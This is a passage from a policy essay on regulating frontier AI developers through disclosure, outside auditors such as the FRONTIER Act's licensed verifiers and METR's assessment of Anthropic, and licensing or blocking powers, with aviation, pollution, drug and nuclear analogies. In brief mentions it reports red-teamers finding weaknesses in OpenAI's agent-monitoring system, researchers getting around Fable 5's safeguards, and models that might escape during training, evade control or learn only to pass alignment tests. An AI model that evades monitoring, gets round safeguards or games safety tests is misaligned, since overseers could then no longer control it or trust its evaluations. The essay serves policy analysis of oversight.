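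It is less clear how much of the overall decline was real. There were no comparable figures from before the inventory, and other pollution rules became stricter in the same years. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold and no longer had to report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* that government air monitors did not always show the large drops that companies reported.

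A study of drinking water is better designed. A 1996 federal law required water suppliers to tell customers every year about contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and compared how the two groups changed. It estimated that mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. The comparison removes trends common to both groups, but larger suppliers may have improved for other reasons.

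Few households can change their water supplier, so lost sales can hardly explain this result. Complaints, local politics or managers' dislike of embarrassment are more likely explanations. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the potential victims of an accident are often not customers and so can't take their business elsewhere either.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous example, though now a disputed one. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers paid more attention to hygiene. They also compared the county's hospital admissions for foodborne illness with those in the rest of California, and attributed a 20% fall to the grades.

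Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in hospital admissions with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. California's largest salmonella outbreak on record had hit the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway. The same method showed the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed their grading. This undermines the claim about health but not the finding that inspection scores rose. Higher scores are weaker evidence of better hygiene, however, because inspectors may score more generously when they know that one point separates an A from a B.

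### What aviation keeps confidential

Some safety information is easier to collect if nobody learns who supplied it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

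The Federal Aviation Administration responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names, alerts the industry to hazards and publishes the reports in a database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. People have filed more than two million reports. The system's effect on accidents is hard to isolate because it covers the whole country and the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report. The evidence that it works is therefore mostly individual hazards it helped to identify.

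Such a system is well suited to mistakes like those at Irregular. As soon as one developer discovered the open internet connection, a neutral body could have warned the contractor's other clients without naming anyone. SB 53 creates no such channel. California may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not list other developers as recipients. They have to wait for an anonymised annual summary, which starts in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. SB 53 also promises no leniency to a developer that promptly reports its own mistake.

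### Applying this to AI

Water suppliers test for the same contaminants against the same legal limits, and the larger ones mailed their results to customers. The Toxics Release Inventory lists pounds of each chemical, so a journalist or investor could quickly rank companies. In both cases, companies also knew how to reduce the numbers that made them look bad. Disclosure seems to work best under these conditions, although a handful of studies cannot establish a general rule.

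AI release reports are hard to compare. Each developer chooses its own tests, sets its own danger thresholds and describes the results in its own words, so a reader who has two reports still cannot tell which model is safer. The Illinois General Assembly requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to collect but not to compare. A legislature could also require every large developer to run the same few tests and publish the scores. Developers might then train their models specifically to pass those tests, so the tests would have to change often.

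Incident counts would be comparable only if every developer looked for incidents equally hard. Otherwise the company with the best monitoring would report the most incidents and look the most dangerous. Aviation's approach is therefore a better starting point for incident reporting than public rankings. It protects those who report, removes names from the reports and quickly warns the rest of the industry.

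Neither approach would assure developers that their rivals aren't racing. A company that intends to race in secret has a strong incentive to publish a reassuring report, and its rivals know this. To be assured, they would need frequent information from someone who has access to the company's systems and no stake in the result.

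## Can paid outside auditors check AI developers reliably?

An outside auditor could examine a developer's systems and report to the government, the public and perhaps the developer's rivals. But in most proposals the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that is too critical may lose a customer. How much this matters depends on what the auditor has to judge and on whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

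### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing every new model for hacking ability before release. A compliance auditor looks for test records dated before the release. Someone assessing adequacy also asks whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model, and whether the company would then hold it back.

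Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares auditing to grading an essay. Checking that a student has answered the question is quick, but judging the arguments takes much more work. Compliance audits are cheaper and leave less room for opinion, but they give developers a reason to promise little, as does SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

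Assessing whether safeguards are adequate avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what counts as adequate. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It sets no numerical limit, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It also leaves unclear whether beating a foreign rival counts as a benefit. If it does, an assessor could accept more risk because of the race the law is meant to restrain.

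### Three designs

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Anthropic's leaked draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the outsider judges | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Catastrophic risk from models and practices |
| Who may do the work | A third party with relevant expertise | An organization with a federal licence | Any evaluator that certifies itself |
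| Who hires the outsider | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Licence to lose | No | Yes | No |

The annual Illinois audits start in 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and sends it to the state.

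The FRONTIER Act requires a similar annual audit of large developers. It bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess adequacy. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its planned tests and methods.

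In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under the bill, evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk but would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim still considers the bill's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

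Hashim attributes the draft's weaknesses to Anthropic's experience as a target of the executive branch. This reflects a real concern, since a government that licenses verifiers could revoke the licence of one whose findings it disliked. But without a licensing authority, nobody can remove a verifier that approves everything.

### One cycle under the FRONTIER Act

For a very large developer, an ordinary assessment under section 5 would go as follows:

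1. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back bad news. The report lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
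3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about them.
4. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends this opinion to the Commerce Department, along with a summary of the findings. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

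The verifier must also send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new information overturns an earlier finding. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order.

The bill does not require the developer to publish the verifier's opinion, so outsiders might read about a weakness without learning whether the company's response was adequate. The developer can redact trade secrets, as in its other published reports, but here the Commerce Department could review whether a redaction was justified.

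Access to so much confidential material would make verifiers obvious targets for thieves. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the "aggressive auditing regime" in the bill's June predecessor could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). METR, a nonprofit evaluator that already works inside several developers, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

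The timetable is slow for an AI race. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. A developer would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and its first report could take another six months. Even if the department issued a licence on the day the rules appeared, the first report might not arrive until two years after enactment. An 18-month takeoff, like the one Gan models, could be over by then.

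### What a verifier stands to lose

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI objected to Anthropic's draft, arguing that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", Hashim reports. He was not criticising the FRONTIER Act, which he called "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King. But developers would also choose their verifiers under that bill, so verifiers would face the same pressure. It is unclear whether the threat of losing a licence would be enough to offset it.

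Suppose a verifier has k clients that pay equal fees, and one of them has a serious weakness. If the verifier reports the weakness, the client switches to a competitor with probability q, so the expected loss is q fees. If the verifier hides it, the government finds out with probability p and revokes the verifier's licence. The verifier then loses all k fees, so the expected loss is pk fees. Reporting the weakness is therefore more profitable than hiding it when pk > q, or p > q/k.

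If a critical report drives the client away half the time, a verifier with five clients has a financial reason to report honestly only if it expects at least a 10% chance of being caught hiding a problem and losing its licence. A verifier with one client needs to expect a 50% chance, because losing that client would cost it as much as losing the licence. Few developers would be large enough to need a verifier, so if several verifiers shared the market, most of them would have only one or two clients. The example leaves out professional pride and future business, but it suggests that a competitive market for verifiers, which the bill's supporters want, could weaken the threat of revocation.

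King is more optimistic about competition among verifiers. He expects it to attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts, and thinks developers will avoid verifiers known to be slow or incompetent. That is plausible, but developers might also avoid thorough verifiers, since thorough work takes longer and costs more.

Several provisions counter this. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on the verifiers' independence and on barriers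 to entering the market.

Lawsuits would add almost no deterrent, because a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury resulting from the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even a verifier that had lied would owe nothing if a model it approved caused a cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage but injured nobody.

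Some protection from liability makes sense, because a single disaster could produce claims far larger than any auditing firm or its insurer could pay, and without protection the best-qualified organizations might refuse the work. But the bill could have capped a verifier's liability at some multiple of its fees, so that it would still risk losing money over a bad assessment. As written, the bill relies almost entirely on the regulator to catch and punish bad assessments.

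### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative, run with the regulator's help.

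They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. In the comparison group, the old system continued. In the other group, the regulator changed several things at once:

- It assigned auditors to plants at random.
- It paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings.
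- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some firms audited plants both with and without the new rules during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear that the regulator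 would close them.

The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The FRONTIER Act includes a partial version of one reform by letting the Commerce Department order repeat assessments, but it does not require the department to do so regularly or at random. Developers would still choose their verifiers and negotiate the fees.

Congress could go further by having the department assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. In the calculation above, this would reduce q to zero, because a client could no longer leave, and even a small chance of detection would make honesty the more profitable choice for the verifier. The main drawback is that an assigned verifier may know less about the developer's systems than one the developer would have chosen. There may also be very few qualified organizations, in which case assigning them at random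 would achieve little.

AI assessments are also harder to recheck than smokestack readings. A second technician can repeat a particulate reading and compare it with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. If a second auditor disagreed with the first, it would often be unclear which was wrong, so the government would struggle to punish a lenient auditor. Gujarat's system would transfer most easily to compliance questions, such as whether a company ran a promised test, and to specific measurements that someone else can repeat.

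### When Boeing's staff worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than relying on paid outsiders by letting manufacturers' own employees approve many parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

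Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. FAA engineers did not review it in detail until after the first crash, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020). In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

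The case does not show that delegation always fails. Manufacturers' employees had done most of the FAA's certification work for decades, during which flying became much safer. Boeing also withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, so a regulator that did all the work itself might still have missed it. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees and barred companies from interfering with them.

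Licensed AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees, since they would not work for the developer. But a regulator that relies on others for technical judgment can lose the ability to tell when that judgment is poor. The Commerce Department would need its own experts to choose what to recheck and to understand the results. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the predecessor bill was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

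### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators have already done similar work by agreement with developers. In early 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use.

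Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The team wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to notice a danger. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on this for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined test scores, training compute, staffing and internal use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

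METR's access was limited, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

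Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a serious argument in a race, because publishing a faster research method helps everyone go faster. But Anthropic decided what to redact while also benefiting from the secrecy. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would at least have received the unredacted version.

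With its access, METR still exposed something that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had obscured. There, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly below 2 in the private version and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

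The difference is small, but it is close to a figure at which readers might expect the company to act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence.

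These criticisms count against the idea that METR simply approves what Anthropic does, but they do not make METR independent in the way a financial auditor has to be. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

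An auditor that refuses payment can still have reasons to be lenient. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, and without access it could evaluate little. A legal right of access would therefore matter even for an auditor that charges nothing.

Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would particularly want to know how a developer splits its compute. In Gan's model, that split sets the developer's pace, and an auditor could confirm it without revealing any research methods. The FRONTIER Act would make such a check harder to drop, because a very large developer would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day for withholding information reasonably necessary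 for an assessment.

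## What would licensing, or a power to block a model, achieve?

An auditor can report a dangerous model, but only someone with legal authority can stop it. A legislature can grant that authority through licensing, which bars anyone from training or releasing a covered model until a regulator approves, or through a blocking power, which lets developers go ahead unless the regulator intervenes.

### Who has to prove what

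An applicant for a licence must show that its model is safe enough, whereas a government that wants to block a model must show that it is too dangerous. This difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the model then stays unreleased under licensing but can be released under a blocking power.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that tests give a clear and correct answer for half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. A power to block models stops the 5 that tests show to be dangerous and lets the other 5 through. Licensing stops all 10, but it also delays the 45 safe models with unclear results until better evidence arrives. Licensing is the better choice if stopping one more dangerous model is worth more than delaying nine safe ones. Better tests would reduce the number of unclear cases without changing that ratio.

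Licensing is normal in other safety-critical industries. CFG, a European think tank, found that government agencies in those industries commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and developers must show that they meet it.

### From the 2023 proposal to a cap on risk

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known early case for licensing AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce both. Enforcement could include requiring a licence to deploy frontier models, and potentially to develop them. They also warned that a badly balanced regime could stifle innovation. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency, but Congress did not create one.

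The president could not easily impose licensing alone. In an older memo, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) reviewed eleven sets of existing powers and concluded that they could not supply a full licensing regime for chips, training and release. It singled out export controls as a promising partial substitute. It also noted that the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements the president has approved. In LawAI's view, such an agreement could even set a pace for training runs.

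Later proposals often rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. An AI developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and cite tests in which experts tried hard to get such help and failed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that writing the argument out makes its weak points easier to find, and that regulators could use the safety case to check compliance.

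A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed a widespread assumption among those who prepared the case that the aircraft was safe anyway.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has turned the idea into something like a continuing licence. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several outside assessors get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the risk of the company's operations over a coming period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a cap. A company could meet the cap by slowing down,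 choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves.

In their example, three companies may each run an existential risk of roughly 1% a month, which brings the total risk to about 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. They acknowledge that this is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly cap limits total risk only if the government adjusts it to the length of the takeoff. At exactly 1% a month each, three companies would reach a total of 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, each company's cap would have to be just under 0.6% a month.

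Nobody can currently measure such risks to a fraction of a percentage point, and Lifland and colleagues concede that companies would press the assessors for low estimates. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes assessing the risks with forecasting programs that have read-only access to every developer's code, training runs and research notes. These programs would be faster than human assessors and harder to lobby. But Abaluck would build them on frontier models, so they might share the blind spots of the models they assess.

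### Export controls as an improvised licence

The US government has already stopped two models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred access from abroad and by foreigners inside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 widely only that week, responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

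The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Two weeks later it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and by 30 June it had lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the process in terms that suggest licensing, saying his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

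The episode shows that the government can stop a model within a day. But because it acted without published criteria, other developers could not tell what they had to do to avoid the same treatment. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) asserted that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

### Three powers to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would replace the current improvised approach with a defined procedure. Anthropic's leaked draft would let a court decide. The European Commission has had its own power over general-purpose models since August 2026.

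| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | European Commission |
| What the order can stop | Development, release and internal use | Release or use | Sale or supply in the EU |
| Danger needed | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | No fixed level, but the measure must be necessary and appropriate |
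| Who must justify the order | The Secretary | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
| Role of the courts | Limited review after a final order | Full decision before any order | Review after the decision |

Under section 8, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing before the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, and could overturn the final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable.

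The power applies more widely than the bill's other main duties. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold, including a research company with no revenue. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers.

Section 8 would also bar all officials, including the president, from restricting a model by any other route on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An export order like June's would remain possible only if it rested mainly on other grounds.

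A mistaken order to block a model could hurt its developer's chances in the race. With the inputs of Gan's main case, losing 45 days of progress would lower a developer's odds of beating each rival by about 11%. Rivals therefore have a reason to report dangers in one another's models, and also to exaggerate them.

The European power covers less of a developer's work. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and it mostly leaves out purely internal use. A developer that had to withdraw a model from Europe would lose European customers, but it could keep training the model's successor and using the withdrawn model to speed up its research.

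### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The draft lists three sources of danger: a biological weapon, a model that evades its developer's controls and a cyberattack. The possible harm must also reach the level that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim reports that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either.

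Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also bar every other agency or official from suspending a model (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and state courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law overriding state rules should at least create federal ones that can change over time.

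Anthropic replied that the bill contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, however, Anthropic's June framework proposed testing modelled on aviation, with a government able to block or reverse deployments that failed. OpenAI's competing proposal gave its evaluator no blocking power. Anthropic had also wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz (2026)). After the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, but it made no such promise about the court's role.

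The government shut down Anthropic's two best models within days of that June framework, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, calling Anthropic "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. A court offers real protection against a political or careless order, and federal judges can act within hours in an emergency. But they have no technical staff, and a rule against deferring to experts leaves them to judge a disputed test result alone.

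Congress could reduce both risks by letting an agency order take effect at once but lapse after, for example, two weeks unless a judge confirmed it. A dangerous model would then be offline while the court considered the evidence, and an official acting on a grudge could not keep a model offline for long.

### When a licence changes the race

Unlike an audit or a report, a licensing regime can withhold the prize itself. In the first payoff table, a developer that cut safety while its rival was careful earned 6 instead of 5. Suppose an authority detects careless work with probability d and refuses the licence, so that the careless model does no damage and a licensed rival takes the whole prize. Cutting safety against a careful rival then earns 6(1 − d), which is less than 5 once d exceeds about 17%. Above about 22%, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. The authority can therefore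 miss most careless work and still deter it, because a developer refused a licence earns nothing.

This result depends on refusing the licence before the damage happens and before the race is over. If the law covers only release, a developer can train a model without approval and use it internally to design the next one. It may race harder while it waits for a licence, because chips that would have served customers are free for research. A model can also escape during training and cause an accident before its developer applies to release it. A licence meant to reduce racing therefore has to cover training and internal use, which are harder to observe than a public launch.

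Licensing must apply to all rivals, or the developers it delays will fall behind. In Gan's main case, three evenly matched developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. If licensing delays only one of them by six months, its chance falls to 24% and each rival's rises to 38%. If the same delay applies to all three, nobody falls behind. An emergency order aimed at one company delays only that company. It may prevent an accident there, but it leaves the others with as much reason to hurry as before.

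Foreign developers limit what a national licence can achieve. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months. They think China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If that estimate is right, the United States could delay its developers through licensing for some months without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. The estimate is based on judgment rather than measurement.

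### Medicines after 1962

American drug law first used a blocking power, then a licence. Under a 1938 law, a company notified the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of a new drug and could sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market under this law by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug works and get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The blocking power had already kept out the drug that led to licensing, but this had depended heavily on one stubborn official.

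In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He saw little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated that its cost to patients was equal to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

Later work supports part of this. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain during the 1960s, so regulation probably explains some of the decline but not all of it. There is less support for Peltzman's view that useless drugs were rare. By 1984,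 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective in its review of drugs approved under the old law.

Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more staff, in return for deadlines on its reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. A licensing office for AI that could not hire enough experts would probably cause similar delays.

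Peltzman's calculation does not carry over directly to AI. The patients he studied bore both the harm from bad drugs and the loss of good ones, whereas a catastrophic AI accident would mostly hurt people who had no say in buying the system, which strengthens the case for licensing. But a clinical trial can show fairly clearly whether a drug works, and nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI system will stay under control.

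Under current drug rules, a company may begin human trials 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects, but it needs approval to sell the drug. An AI law could make a similar compromise by requiring notice before training and a licence before release. If the main danger is loss of control during research, however, the law should require a licence before training.

### Nuclear power

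American nuclear plants need a licence before construction and operation, and their safety record is excellent. Even the accident at Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths from radiation. As with INPO's peer reviews, there is no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this record is due to licensing.

The plants also became very expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that American reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. South Korea's costs fell over time, so licensing is compatible with falling costs. Safety rules also only partly explain the rise in American costs. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*,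 attributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour.

Licensing review accounted for only part of the delay in opening the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the reactors did not enter service until 2023 and 2024. A four-year review would still be far too long for AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

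Not building a nuclear reactor can also lead to deaths, because coal often replaces it. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009. A nuclear regulator is held responsible for accidents at the plants it licenses, but not for deaths caused by the coal plants that run instead. An AI regulator could be similarly cautious about a model that would speed up medical research, because patients would never know that the model might have saved them.

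### Large firms and poorly informed regulators

Licensing can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that the 1962 drug rules severely reduced research productivity at small American companies but had much milder effects on large ones, whose sales benefited from the weaker competition. OpenAI warns against "locking today's industry structure into law" in its blueprint for federal rules.

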